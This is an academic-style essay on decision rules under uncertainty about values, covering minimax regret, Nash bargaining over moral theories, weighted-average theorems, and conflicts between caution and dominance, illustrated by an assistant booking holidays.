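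The central axiom is negative certainty independence, a weakened form of independence. If a lottery p is at least as good as a sure sum x, then mixing both with a third lottery, at the same odds, must leave p's mixture at least as good as x's. The agent may therefore favour a sure sum for its certainty, but it can't start to favour the sum over p once mixing has removed that certainty. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also derive the rule from incomplete preferences. If an agent satisfies the other standard conditions and takes the sure sum whenever it cannot say that the lottery is at least as good, the only complete ranking that consistently extends its preferences is cautious expected utility with the original set of functions.

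### Minimax regret and the menu

Minimax regret scores an option by its largest shortfall, so the score depends on what else is available. The table leaves out the toss.

| Menu | Largest regret for X | Largest regret for Y | Largest regret for Z | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y and Z | 10 | 10 | 6 | Z |
| X and Z | 4 | – | 6 | X |
| Y and Z | – | 4 | 6 | Y |
| X and Y | 10 | 10 | – | either |

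With all three trips available, the assistant would book the lakeside town, but in a choice between the town and just one of the other trips, it would book the other trip. When only the mountains and the town are available, the highest score on candidate 2 is 4, and the mountains fall short of it by 4. Adding the city raises the highest score to 10, so the mountains then fall short by 10.

With two candidates and two options, the rule always selects the option with the higher total, because one option's advantage on a candidate is the other's regret there. It therefore selects the mountains, which total 10, over the town, which totals 8. With three candidates, choices between pairs can form a cycle. Suppose three trips are worth (2, 2, 4), (5, 0, 2) and (3, 3, 0). The second beats the first, with a largest regret of 2 against 3. The third beats the second, also by 2 against 3, and the first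 beats the third by 1 against 4.

A defender of the rule can argue that a mistake should be measured against the best alternative that was available. If the client turns out to be a city person and the city was never on offer, booking the mountains deprives the client of only the 4 that the lakeside town would have brought. This makes sense when the client has settled tastes that the assistant doesn't know. If the client's values are indeterminate, nobody will ever learn which shortfall was the real one, so it is less clear why the choice should depend on the largest.

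The dependence on the menu also makes the agent easy to steer. A travel agent who earns a commission on lakeside holidays could move the assistant from the mountains to the lake by offering a city trip that the assistant won't book. An extra option has no such effect if an existing alternative beats it under every candidate utility function, because it then never sets a new best value and the other regrets stay the same.

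### Bargaining between candidates

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and others suggested that a person torn between moral theories should imagine them as delegates to a parliament, who bargain and vote on what the person does. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, make one part of this idea precise. They leave out the voting and apply a standard solution from bargaining theory, named after the mathematician John Nash. If pᵢ is the agent's credence in theory i (how probable the agent thinks it is) and dᵢ is what the theory gets if the bargaining fails, the agent chooses the option that maximises

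(EU₁(L) − d₁)^p₁ · (EU₂(L) − d₂)^p₂ · …

among the options that are at least as good as d on every theory. Equal credences don't change the order of the products, so the table above omits them. Rescaling a theory rescales its disagreement value too, so the choice doesn't require a common scale.

Maximising the product is the same as maximising the credence-weighted average of the logarithms of the theories' gains. Because logarithms grow more and more slowly, the first units of gain for a theory count for more than later ones. If an option gives one theory nothing beyond its disagreement value, the product is 0.

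When two people bargain, the disagreement point is what happens if they fail to agree. Bargaining between theories is only a metaphor, so the disagreement point has to be chosen. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider the lowest value available to each theory, the result of letting a randomly drawn theory decide, and doing nothing. The choice can change how options rank. If the disagreement point is staying at home, worth 3 on candidate 1 and 1 on candidate 2, the fair toss scores (5 − 3) · (5 − 1) = 8, but a lottery with a 60% chance of the mountains scores (6 − 3) · (4 − 1) = 9. The better lottery favours candidate 1 because staying at home is worth more on candidate 1 than on candidate 2.

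With a fixed disagreement point, removing options that the agent would not have chosen never changes the choice, unlike under minimax regret. But if the disagreement point is the lowest value on the menu, adding a terrible option can change the choice. In one case, a grant-maker is torn between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans. Cash transfers are worth (10, 10), a vegan leafleting campaign (20, 0), and the eradication of a disease that mostly affects humans (15, 9). The lowest values are 10 and 0. With equal credences, eradication wins because the product of its gains over these values is 45, while the other two options score 0. Then someone proposes migraine research that would inject rats with a vast number of randomly chosen chemicals, worth (−50, 0). The lowest value on the first theory falls to −50, and cash transfers now beat eradication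 by 600 to 585. To avoid this, the grant-maker can set the disagreement point using only the options that no alternative improves on.

A harder problem is that the answer depends on whether the agent makes its decisions separately or together. Their example is Jenny, who must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support homeless people. One theory cares mostly about the donation and the other mostly about the killing:

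| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Support homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If Jenny treats the decisions separately, the two equally probable theories conflict directly in each, and the Nash solution is to toss a coin both times. The two tosses together have an expected value of (0, 0). If she treats the decisions as one, the Nash solution is to let two die and reduce extinction risk, which gives (9, 9). If she sums each theory's values over the two decisions, maximising a weighted average leads to this combination either way, because she can maximise each part separately.

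The Nash solution also supports splitting donations, which people often want to do when they are torn between a theory that favours fighting poverty and one that favours animal welfare. If value rises in proportion to spending, an average ranks giving everything to one cause highest, or ranks all splits equally. The Nash solution, with the lowest available values as the disagreement point, divides the money in proportion to the credences. But it ranks a weighted coin toss for the whole sum equally highly, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that these donors would be just as happy with the toss. Maxmin has the same limitation in the holiday case, where it gives the coin toss and a guaranteed (5, 5) the same score.

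Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, defend proportional splitting for many donations, and note that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way. They also show that it cannot be a general rule. In their Mining Safari case, a flood threatens ten giraffes in shaft A and twenty canaries in shaft B. The rescuer is equally torn between Peter Singer's view, on which a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's, and Shelly Kagan's, on which it counts a quarter as much. Using all the bricks to block one shaft saves the animals inside it and drowns the others. Dividing the bricks between the shafts kills all the animals, while doing nothing lets some in each shaft survive.

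| Option | Singer | Kagan | Lowest value | Average | Largest regret | Nash product from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Block B | 20 | 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 5 | 100 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 128 |
| Divide the bricks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

Dividing the bricks is the equivalent of splitting a donation, and both theories rank it last. Maxmin recommends blocking shaft A, the equal-weight average shaft B, and minimax regret and the Nash solution neither. Kaczmarek and colleagues respond by treating the theories as cooperating parties, each taking account of what the others would do with their share.

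In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged their bargaining approach worse than at least one version of averaging. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they call the comparison an open question, because averaging achieves many of the same results as bargaining when each theory's scale is set from its structure.

### Weighted averages and what the theorems prove

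The best-known argument for averaging doesn't assume that the agent has any weights. *A fungibility theorem*, a LessWrong post that restates a result by Stuart Armstrong, begins with a set of policies and several functions V₁ to Vₙ that measure what the agent cares about. It assumes that mixing is possible: for any two policies and any odds, some third policy gives the corresponding average on every function. Now take a policy that no alternative improves on, meaning that none is better on one function and at least as good on the rest. The theorem states that this policy maximises

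c₁V₁ + c₂V₂ + … + cₙVₙ

for some constants, none of them negative and not all zero. An agent whose policy maximises no such sum could therefore get more of something it values without giving up any of the rest.

With two candidates, each option can be plotted as a point, with its value on candidate 1 on the horizontal axis and its value on candidate 2 on the vertical. An agent that can mix options at any odds can reach every point between them, so the mountains, the city and the lakeside town produce a filled triangle with corners at (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). The toss is at (5, 5), in the middle of the longest side. The points that are better on both candidates lie above and to the right of it, in a region that doesn't overlap the triangle. A straight line can always separate two convex shapes that don't overlap. Here the line runs along the longest side, and the weights are the coefficients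 in its equation, ½v₁ + ½v₂ = 5. Neither weight can be negative, because the line would then slope upwards and cut into the region of better points.

Without mixing, there may be no such line, which is why maximality can permit the lakeside town although no weights rank it first.

The economist John Harsanyi reached a similar conclusion about combining the preferences of different people, but his theorem assumes that the planner already has a utility function. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, proved a closer result about statistical procedures for making decisions from data when a parameter is unknown. A Bayes solution is a procedure that minimises expected loss for some prior probabilities over the parameter. Wald showed that, under weak conditions, for any other procedure there is a Bayes solution that does at least as well whatever the parameter's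 true value. The possible parameter values correspond to the candidates, and the prior corresponds to the weights.

Wald also proposed the minmax rule, which guards against the worst parameter value. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, concludes that someone who follows Wald's approach, even with this rule, always chooses as if maximising expected utility with some prior, although their preferences may not fit any prior. *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (2022) applies the idea to finance. If investors can place limit orders, which set their trading price in advance, cautious investing looks the same as ordinary expected utility maximisation.

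The possibility of mixing is essential here too. In the urn experiment by Kuzmics and colleagues, subjects could mix only by using the two draws. One available plan was to bet on white if both draws were yellow and on green otherwise. No other plan dominates this one, but no prior makes it the best, and nobody chose it.

In the holiday case, a maxmin agent that can mix the three trips at any odds chooses the fair toss, which also maximises the equal-weight average. But the mountains and the city have the same average as the toss, so maximising the average doesn't explain why the agent chooses the toss over them. The equal weights also depend on the menu, because they are the weights that minimise the value of the best available option. With weight w on candidate 1, the best option is worth the larger of 10w and 10(1 − w), which is lowest, at 5, when w is ½.

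Suppose the lakeside town has no rooms left and a shorter city break worth (0, 5) replaces the full week in the city. Maxmin now chooses the mountains with probability ⅓ and the short break otherwise. This mixture is worth about 3.33 on each candidate, and it maximizes the weighted average only if candidate 1 has weight ⅓. An agent that kept equal weights would book the mountains, worth 5 on average against 2.5 for the break. So no fixed weights reproduce the maxmin agent's choices on both menus.

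Commenters on *A fungibility theorem* objected that a procedure can avoid every unanimous mistake on each menu and still not be equivalent to maximising one weighted sum. The reply was that an agent with probabilities over the menus it will face can choose one policy for all of them. Suppose an agent will choose between the mountains and a city trip, and the city trip is equally likely to be the full week or the short break. If the agent applies maxmin to each menu separately, it expects about 4.17 on each candidate utility function. If it plans instead to book the full city week when it can and the mountains otherwise, it expects 5 on each. That plan maximises the equal-weight sum on both menus.

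If an agent can commit to a plan and estimate which menus it will face, this is a good reason for it to use the same weights throughout. The theorem doesn't determine which weights to use, because it shows only that some weights fit whichever unbeaten option the agent has already selected. The set of policies worth adopting also depends on the agent's beliefs, and the post leaves open whether those should be its present or earlier beliefs.

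Two clients who agree on a trip by bargaining could then calculate the weights that would select it. If they gave those weights to their assistant, it would recommend the trip they had already chosen. To guide a choice they haven't made yet, they need weights from another source, such as evidence about which candidate is correct or an agreement about how much influence each client should have.

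## Why aversion to value uncertainty conflicts with dominance

An assistant can want to play safe between its candidate utility functions without having any weights for them. In the holiday example, that wish conflicts with dominance in three steps:

1. Caution: the assistant prefers the lakeside town, worth (4, 4), to both the mountains, worth (10, 0), and the city, worth (0, 10).
2. Outcome dominance: it therefore prefers the town to the coin toss, which can only yield the mountains or the city.
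3. Unanimity: it prefers the toss to the town, because the toss has an expected utility of 5 on each candidate and the town only 4.

The assistant would have to prefer each of the two options to the other. The argument doesn't assume that the assistant can rank all its options, or that its preferences are transitive or satisfy independence. It doesn't require a common scale either, since neither dominance condition compares one candidate's numbers with another's. A town worth (6, 6) would not create this conflict, because no lottery between the mountains and the city beats it on both candidates.

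### From one example to a weighted sum

A milder form of caution doesn't escape the conflict if the agent ranks every sure outcome. The general result needs these assumptions:

- Each candidate evaluates a lottery by its expected utility.
- The agent's ranking of sure outcomes depends only on their values under the candidates. It is complete, transitive and continuous, so a small enough change in the values never reverses a strict preference.
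- The values fill the whole space: for any combination of numbers, some outcome has those values.
- The agent satisfies unanimity and outcome dominance.

The agent therefore ranks sure outcomes by a weighted sum of their values. With two candidates, we can plot each outcome as a point and draw indifference lines through points the agent finds equally good. The proof shows that these lines are straight and parallel.

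Let X and Y be any two equally good outcomes, and let M be a point on the straight line between them. For example, if X is (10, 0) and Y is (0, 10), the halfway point M is (5, 5), which matches the expected utilities of a fair coin toss between X and Y.

Suppose the agent preferred M to X and Y. By continuity, it would also prefer an outcome Z slightly below the line, such as (4.9, 4.9), to both of them. Outcome dominance would then require it to rank Z above the toss, while unanimity would require the opposite. Now suppose it preferred X and Y to M. It would also prefer them to an outcome slightly above the line, such as (5.1, 5.1). Outcome dominance would then require it to rank the toss above this outcome, and unanimity would again require the opposite. Because the ranking is complete, M must be exactly as good as X and Y. Changing the odds of the toss gives the same result for every other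 point between X and Y.

The indifference line also continues straight past its ends. Let W be a point beyond Y, so that some lottery over X and W has Y's values. Suppose the agent preferred W to Y. We can lower W on both candidates by little enough that the agent still prefers it to Y, and raise X by a far smaller amount, so that the agent now prefers X to Y as well. Now take the lottery over these adjusted outcomes at the original odds. By outcome dominance, the agent must prefer it to Y. But its expected utilities are slightly below Y's on both candidates, so by unanimity the agent must prefer Y. If the agent preferred Y to W instead, raising W and lowering X would produce the same contradiction.

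Every outcome lies on such a line, because we can find a second outcome exactly as good by raising or lowering both values of any other point together until it passes from worse to better. Two different indifference lines cannot cross, since transitivity would then make everything on both equally good, including pairs in which one outcome is better on both candidates. Straight lines in a plane that never meet are parallel, so they all have an equation of the form w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ = constant, with the same weights. Unanimity rules out negative weights. With more candidates, the lines become flat surfaces and the same steps apply.

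The result doesn't determine the weights. One of them may be zero, so an agent that completely ignores candidate 2 satisfies every assumption. If the agent's preferences over lotteries are also transitive, the same weights rank any two lotteries whose weighted sums differ, because a suitable pair of sure outcomes lies between them.

Without the assumption that the values fill the whole space, an agent could satisfy unanimity and outcome dominance even if the candidates' weights varied. Suppose all values lay between 0 and 10, and an agent ranked outcomes by (v₁ + 10)/(30 − v₂) and lotteries by applying the same formula to their expected utilities. Its indifference lines would be straight but fan out, so that candidate 2 had a third of candidate 1's weight among the worst outcomes and equal weight among the best. This agent would still violate statewise dominance. Like the others, it couldn't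 prefer the lakeside town to both other trips, because the three-step argument doesn't depend on the range of values.

### The order of aggregation

The toss has four values, one for each combination of a candidate and a side of the coin. The agent can combine them in two orders.

| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Lowest in the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads (mountains) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Tails (city) | 0 | 10 | 0 |
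| Average over the coin | 5 | 5 | |

Maxmin starts with the columns, so it satisfies unanimity but not outcome dominance. Expected worst case satisfies outcome dominance but not unanimity, because it starts with the rows. A weighted average gives the same answer in either order, but it can't rank the town above both other trips.

Rules other than taking a minimum can have the same problem. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, compare two fair tosses that affect two people. The first yields utilities of (9, 81) or (81, 9), and the second yields (25, 64) or (64, 25). Each person expects 45 from the first toss and 44.5 from the second. A planner with a mild preference for equality might add up the square roots of the two utilities. Applying this rule to the outcomes gives 12 for the first toss and 13 for the second, but applying it to the expected utilities ranks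 the first toss higher. The ranking therefore depends on whether the planner applies the rule before or after taking expectations.

Li, Rohde and Wakker (2024), in *The Deceptive Beauty of Monotonicity, and the Million-Dollar Question*, treat such disputes as cases of one theorem, which goes back to Nataf in 1948. Each option is represented as a table with a row for each state and a column for each candidate utility function. The theorem assumes that the agent's ranking of all such tables is complete, transitive and continuous, and that raising any single entry improves the option. If improving a row always improves the option (statewise dominance), and improving a column does too (unanimity), then the option's score must be a sum of separate terms, one for each entry.

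| Result | How candidates evaluate lotteries | What the agent must satisfy | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proof above | Expected utility | A complete, transitive, continuous ranking of sure outcomes; unanimity; outcome dominance | A weighted sum of the candidates |
| Harsanyi's theorem | Expected utility | All the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms; unanimity | A weighted sum of the candidates |
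| Li and colleagues | Any suitably continuous ranking | A complete, transitive, continuous ranking of all options; unanimity; statewise dominance | A sum with one term for each state and candidate |

The theorem about tables rules out a response that the other two results allow, which is that a candidate, such as a moral theory, can have its own attitude to risk. Suppose candidate 1 gave a weight of 0.75 to the worst result of a toss and 0.25 to the best. The toss between the mountains and the city would then be worth only 2.5 on candidate 1, and unanimity would no longer favour the toss over the lakeside town. But the theorem also requires each candidate's own evaluation to be a sum over states. An evaluation that gives extra weight to whichever result is worst isn't such a sum, so an agent that respects that candidate's ranking must violate statewise dominance somewhere.

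Li and colleagues show how easily a researcher can overlook this. Suppose a coin toss determines someone's payments in two years, and they add up the payments for each outcome, then give extra weight to the lower total. They can choose to receive 1 in the first year on either heads or tails. If the second year pays 2 on tails, they want the first payment on heads. If it pays 2 on heads, they want the first payment on tails. Their preference about the first year therefore depends on the second, even though they just add the two years together.

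Li and colleagues think that treating parts of an option separately is most plausible for risk, because events that exclude each other cannot interact. They find it less plausible for different people, and least plausible for different times in one person's life. This suggests that the agent should keep statewise dominance and give up unanimity. But when the agent is ignorant of a client's settled tastes, the candidate utility functions also exclude each other, since at most one is correct. The same reasoning then supports treating the candidates separately, which leads to a sum over the candidates and leaves no room for caution.

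Two clients who share a trip are different, because how one fares can affect how we judge what happens to the other. John Broome compared a toss that gives both people 1 or both 0 with a toss that gives one person 1 and the other 0. Each person has the same chance either way, but someone who cares about equal results prefers the first toss. This supports combining the two people's results within each state before combining across states. Peter Diamond's example supports the opposite order. Giving a prize to one person for certain leads to the same inequality as tossing a coin for it, but only the toss gives the other person a fair chance. Someone persuaded by both examples has to give up statewise dominance and unanimity.

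Doubts about comparing moral value across theories don't remove the original conflict. *Against Moral Hedging* (2015) presents a counterexample to maximising expected moral value and to a larger family of rules, and attributes their failure to a false assumption that such comparisons are meaningful. The three-step argument makes no such comparison. The general proof does assume a complete ranking of outcomes, though, and someone who rejects these comparisons has little reason to think an agent should have one.

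### Lederman's theorem

If the assistant cannot rank the lakeside town against the other two trips, only Negative Dominance rules out preferring the toss. Lederman proves that an agent with such gaps in its preferences cannot always satisfy Negative Dominance if it also satisfies independence.

The proof uses Mira's marbles and matchsticks, which stand for two candidate utility functions. The pair (4, −2) means that she gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles, (−2, 4) means that she loses two matchsticks and gains four marbles, and (0, 0) means that she keeps what she has. She cannot rank (0, 0) against either trade. She prefers more of either good if she has no less of the other. When a gamble changes only one good, she finds it exactly as good as its average result.

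By that standard, a fair coin toss that wins or loses four matchsticks is exactly as good as (0, 0), and so is a fair coin toss that wins or loses four marbles. Independence then implies that an even mixture of the two tosses is also exactly as good as (0, 0). A roll of a fair four-sided die can represent the mixture.

| Die | Original gamble | Improved gamble | After averaging pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
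| 1 | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | (4, −2) |
| 2 | (−4, 0) | (−4, 4) | (−2, 4) |
| 3 | (0, 4) | (0, 4) | (−2, 4) |
| 4 | (0, −4) | (4, −4) | (4, −2) |

The improved gamble adds four marbles on a roll of 2 and four matchsticks on a roll of 4. By independence, Mira prefers it to (0, 0). Rolls of 1 and 4 now both give four matchsticks and differ only in marbles, so she can replace their outcomes with the average, (4, −2). Rolls of 2 and 3 both give four marbles, so she can replace their outcomes with the average, (−2, 4). By independence, the improved gamble is exactly as good as a fair coin toss between (4, −2) and (−2, 4), so Mira prefers that toss to (0, 0). But she prefers neither of its prizes to (0, 0), so she violates Negative Dominance.

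The conflict can arise even if Mira is willing to make some trades between the goods, because the proof only needs amounts a and b for which she cannot rank (a, −b/2) or (−a/2, b) against (0, 0). Losing interest in each good as she gets more of it doesn't avoid the conflict either. Lederman gives another version in which a gamble over one good need not be exactly as good as its average amount. It only has to be exactly as good as some sure amount between its best and worst prizes. This version also requires that, for any amount between a good and a bad one, some odds make a gamble between those two exactly as good as that amount.

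Lederman has a further argument for keeping Negative Dominance. Suppose Mira can keep what she has or make either of two trades, and she has no preference among the three. Her options then change to keeping what she has or tossing a coin to decide which trade she makes. Unanimity requires her to prefer the toss. Someone who dislikes making decisions might have that preference, but Mira doesn't care about coin tosses for their own sake, so Lederman finds the preference baseless in her case.

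Lederman's alternative theory therefore gives up independence. The agent averages a lottery's possible outcomes only if it can rank every pair of them. Mira can rank (4, 4) and (−2, −2), so a toss between them is exactly as good as (1, 1), and she prefers it to (0, 0). She can't rank (4, −2) and (−2, 4), so she needn't prefer a toss between them to (0, 0), even though it has the same average. The theory also includes a form of stochastic dominance that works when the agent cannot rank some outcomes.

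Lederman proves these conditions consistent for an agent that ranks two outcomes only when one has at least as much of both goods. The main idea is that a lottery whose outcomes the agent can fully rank has an average between its best and worst outcomes. If the agent prefers one such lottery to another because its average is higher, the preferred lottery's best outcome must be better than the other's worst outcome, so the preference satisfies Negative Dominance.

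Oddly, in the model used for the proof, the original die gamble is not exactly as good as (0, 0), even though it is an even mixture of two tosses that are. Mixing can take away the security of a certain result, which explains the best-known violations of independence, those Maurice Allais described. Lederman doesn't see how that explanation could apply here. He also looked for a simple utility formula for these preferences but didn't find one, and he leaves open whether a single idea explains all the conditions.

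Mira can also keep a set of utility functions, independence and Negative Dominance if she stops treating one-good gambles as equal to their averages. Lederman's construction includes every utility function that never falls when the amount of either good rises. One of these assigns 1 to any outcome with at least Mira's present amount of both goods and 0 to everything else. On this function, (0, 0) is worth 1 and the toss between (4, −2) and (−2, 4) is worth 0, so she doesn't prefer the toss. But the same function also prevents her from preferring a fair toss that wins a hundred marbles or loses one, a result that few people who want to protect Negative Dominance would want to accept. That toss is worth 0.5, while keeping what she has is worth 1.

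### An argument against incomparability

Tarsney and colleagues question the gaps in preference themselves. Their example involves an artist's life and a banker's life, which they take to be incomparable, and it works even if only one person benefits. "Artist+" is a slightly better artist's life that is still incomparable with the banker's.

| | Lottery 1, heads | Lottery 1, tails | Lottery 2, heads | Lottery 2, tails |
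|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | artist | banker | artist+ | banker |
| Person 2 | banker | artist | artist | banker |

Person 2 has an even chance of each life under either lottery. Person 1 does too, but the artist's life is better under lottery 2. When everyone has the same chance of existing under both lotteries, the principle of Personal Good favours a lottery that is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else, as judged by stochastic dominance. It therefore ranks lottery 2 higher.

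But Negative Dominance implies that lottery 2 can't be better than lottery 1. If two lives are incomparable, then two outcomes that differ only in which of these lives one person has should be incomparable too. So an outcome with two artists or two bankers is incomparable with an outcome with one of each, and a small enough improvement to one artist's life doesn't change this. Neither outcome of lottery 2 is therefore at least as good as either outcome of lottery 1.

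Tarsney and colleagues extend the argument from individual lives to distributions of lives, such as one with more total wellbeing and one with more equality. They then show that if all outcomes are comparable, lotteries with finitely many outcomes and rational probabilities are comparable too. That step requires Personal Good, stochastic dominance, transitivity and the assumption that any sufficiently large group of people could realise any given level of value. Anyone who keeps both Personal Good and Negative Dominance can therefore accept little incomparability.

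They also give two replies that people who believe in incomparability could make. First, whether an artist's life is better than a banker's seems a more basic question than how to rank lotteries, so it would be strange for principles about lotteries to answer it. Second, in some problems with infinitely many people, no complete ranking that meets fairly weak conditions has a finite description.

The two principles also conflict in an example without incomparability. The number of people who exist depends on chance and has no upper limit. In every state, the newest group has one more member than all earlier groups together. Its members have lives worth −1 and everyone else has a life worth 1, so the total is always −1. Yet each person, if they exist, has a two-thirds chance of a good life. Swapping the good and bad lives makes the total 1 in every state but reduces each person's chance of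 a good life to one third. By Personal Good, the first lottery is better, but Negative Dominance rules out preferring it if we judge outcomes by their totals. At least one principle therefore has exceptions, so giving one up in finite cases is less of a loss.

Egalitarians have their own reasons to reject Personal Good, since it ignores how equal the results are. Those who treat incomparability as indeterminacy between complete rankings can more easily reject Negative Dominance, because lottery 2 can be better on every ranking even though the rankings disagree about which outcomes make it better. But if they do, they can no longer use complementary dominance to justify declining the bonus in Hare's case of the two boxes, because complementary dominance implies Negative Dominance.

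### Combining people who are themselves cautious

An assistant's two clients may each be cautious too. Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud (2007), in *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty*, study people who don't know the probabilities of the states and may dislike not knowing them. In their example, two people each judge a policy by its worst state. Result x is worth 0 to the first person and 1 to the second, and result y is worth 1 to the first and 0 to the second. A policy yields x in one state and y in the other. Each person's worst result is 0, so a planner who averages their evaluations also gives the policy 0. A planner who first averages their utilities values both results at 0.5, so the policy's worst state is worth 0.5.

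Their theorem assumes that everyone, including the planner, has a complete, transitive and continuous ranking. On a suitable set of options, such as those that yield the same result in every state, the rankings must satisfy independence and a weak sure-thing principle. For each person, the set must also contain two options between which everyone else is indifferent but that person is not. If the planner respects every unanimous strict preference, then the planner's evaluation is a weighted sum of the people's evaluations, and everyone with positive weight must be neutral towards uncertainty unless one person has all the weight. The conflict remains even if everyone has the same set of possible probabilities.

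Gajdos and colleagues consider two ways to avoid this result. The planner can use the lowest of the people's evaluations, which respects unanimity, but it is unclear which other axioms this satisfies. Or the planner can keep the weighted sum and abandon the weak sure-thing principle. Then a policy with a better result in every state needn't be the better policy, and using maxmin for the holiday has the same drawback.

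Disagreement about probabilities causes a separate problem. Mongin and Pivato explain that if two people maximise expected utility with different utility functions and different probabilities, and agree on at least one comparison, a planner who also maximises expected utility cannot always respect their unanimous preferences. Replacing expected utility with rules that satisfy only statewise dominance, for both the planner and the people, doesn't generally help. Much of the problem comes from what Mongin calls spurious unanimity. Suppose a policy gives person A 20 in state 1 and −10 in state 2, and gives person B the reverse. If A thinks state 1 has probability 0.6 and B thinks state 2 does, each expects 8 and supports the policy, because each thinks the state in which the other loses is more likely.

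This objection doesn't carry over directly to the coin toss between the mountains and the city. The two candidate utility functions differ on which side of the coin is good, but each side has a probability of one half in both calculations, so neither expected utility of 5 results from a mistake about the odds.

Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, allows people to have incomplete preferences and to regard some probability distributions as more plausible than others. A planner who respects unanimity must still give someone zero weight unless at least one distribution is among the most plausible for every person. Even people with very similar beliefs can have no such distribution in common.

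Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, consider people who each have a set of possible probability distributions. Their condition about withheld judgements requires that if nobody finds A at least as good as B, the planner doesn't either. The planner can then give weight to more than one person's tastes only if those people all share a single probability distribution, not just a set of several.

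In their example, a reform gives Ann 30 in state A and −70 in state B, and gives Bob the reverse. Both think the probability of state A is between 0.2 and 0.8. Ann expects 10 from the reform if that probability is 0.8, and Bob expects 10 if it is 0.2, so neither finds the status quo at least as good as the reform at every probability in the range. Under the condition, the planner therefore can't find it at least as good either. But their utilities add up to −40 in each state, so a planner who weights them equally must prefer the status quo. This looks like spurious unanimity again, because although Ann and Bob have the same set of probabilities, each withholds judgement because of a different probability in that set.

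### Conflicts without probabilities

Caution can conflict with dominance even if the agent has one ranking of outcomes and no probabilities. An agent that knows only which outcomes each action could have needs to rank sets of outcomes. *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory* (Geist and Endriss, 2011) starts from a theorem about such rankings that Kannai and Peleg proved in 1984. The theorem's dominance condition requires that adding an outcome better than everything in a set improves the set, and that adding one worse than everything in it makes the set worse. Its independence condition requires that adding the same new outcome to two sets never reverses a strict preference between them. If there are at least six strictly ranked outcomes, no complete and transitive ranking of sets satisfies both conditions.

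Geist and Endriss translated twenty such conditions into logical formulas and used a program to test about a million combinations of them, with up to eight outcomes. In about a day, the program found 84 contradictory combinations from which no condition could be removed without ending the contradiction. They also proved that, for conditions of this form, a contradiction that arises with a few outcomes also arises with more.

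One of them involves caution. Let a, b, c and d be four outcomes, from best to worst. A cautious agent prefers a middling outcome for certain to a set that contains one better and one worse, so it prefers {b} to {a, c}. By independence, adding d to both sets makes {b, d} at least as good as {a, c, d}. Simple dominance ranks {c, d} above {d}, so, by independence again, adding a to both makes {a, c, d} at least as good as {a, d}. So {b, d} is at least as good as {a, d}. But the agent should prefer {a, d}, which has a better best outcome and the same worst one. A 2000 paper treated these conditions as consistent. A 2003 correction identified the mistake but didn't show that the conditions contradict each other.

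The proof doesn't require the agent to rank every pair of sets, and it involves no disagreement between candidate utility functions. Removing the probabilities from the holiday example would therefore not stop caution from conflicting with dominance, at least for an agent that accepts this form of independence.

### Ways out

The assistant can give up the extra caution by using a weighted average of the candidate utility functions and preferring a compromise only when some weights support it. It then needs weights, even if no evidence could supply them. With equal weights, it is also indifferent between sending two clients to the mountains and tossing a coin to decide where they go, although only the toss gives both a chance of the trip they want.

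One option is to give up outcome dominance. An agent that uses maxmin takes the toss, although it knows it will like the result less than the lakeside town. This choice is easier to defend to two clients who accept the toss as fair than to a single client with indeterminate values, who has no competing claims to settle.

**The agent can give up unanimity** by using expected worst case, which protects it from ending up with a trip that is worthless on one candidate. But it can give up a lot of value for this protection, since it would rather take a trip worth 0.1 on both candidates than the toss.

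The agent also has to decide which prospects to treat as outcomes and which as lotteries. Mongin and Pivato report an objection by Hild, Jeffrey and Risse that a consequence in one description is an uncertain prospect in a more detailed one. Suppose the lakeside town is worth (8, 0) in sun and (0, 8) in rain, and that sun and rain are equally likely. The town still averages (4, 4), but its expected worst case falls from 4 to 0. An agent that describes its options in more detail can therefore reverse its choice without learning anything new about the odds or the client.

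An agent that leaves some outcomes unranked can satisfy both unanimity and outcome dominance, but it no longer prefers the lakeside town as the safe choice, because it has no preference between the town and each of the other trips. It must also give up Negative Dominance or accept a restriction, such as Lederman's, on independence or on how it values gambles. Finally, it needs a rule for choosing between unranked options, and that rule may bring back the caution that caused the conflict.

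One way to avoid the conflict is to limit the options. If the assistant can only book trips whose results are certain, it never has to compare the town with the toss, so any degree of caution is compatible with dominance. But flights get cancelled and weather changes, so most real bookings are lotteries. Li and colleagues object to such limits more generally. They argue that if conditions that seem universally right cannot hold when all options are possible, that remains a reason for concern.

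## Learning about values and choosing in sequence

So far the assistant has made one booking and stopped. In practice it can look for clues about the client's tastes before it books, and it can exchange a booking later. Over a sequence of choices, a rule that is defensible at each step can lead to a result that every candidate utility function ranks below another available result.

### Maxmin after a signal

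In a small example from Jessica Taylor, the right trip is worth 5 under each candidate utility function, the wrong one 0 and a compromise 3. Before booking, the assistant receives a signal, such as the photographs on the client's wall, that points to the right trip with probability 0.75, whichever candidate is correct.

| Plan | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountains | 5 | 0 | 0 |
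| City | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Compromise | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Follow the signal | 0.75 · 5 = 3.75 | 0.75 · 5 = 3.75 | 3.75 |

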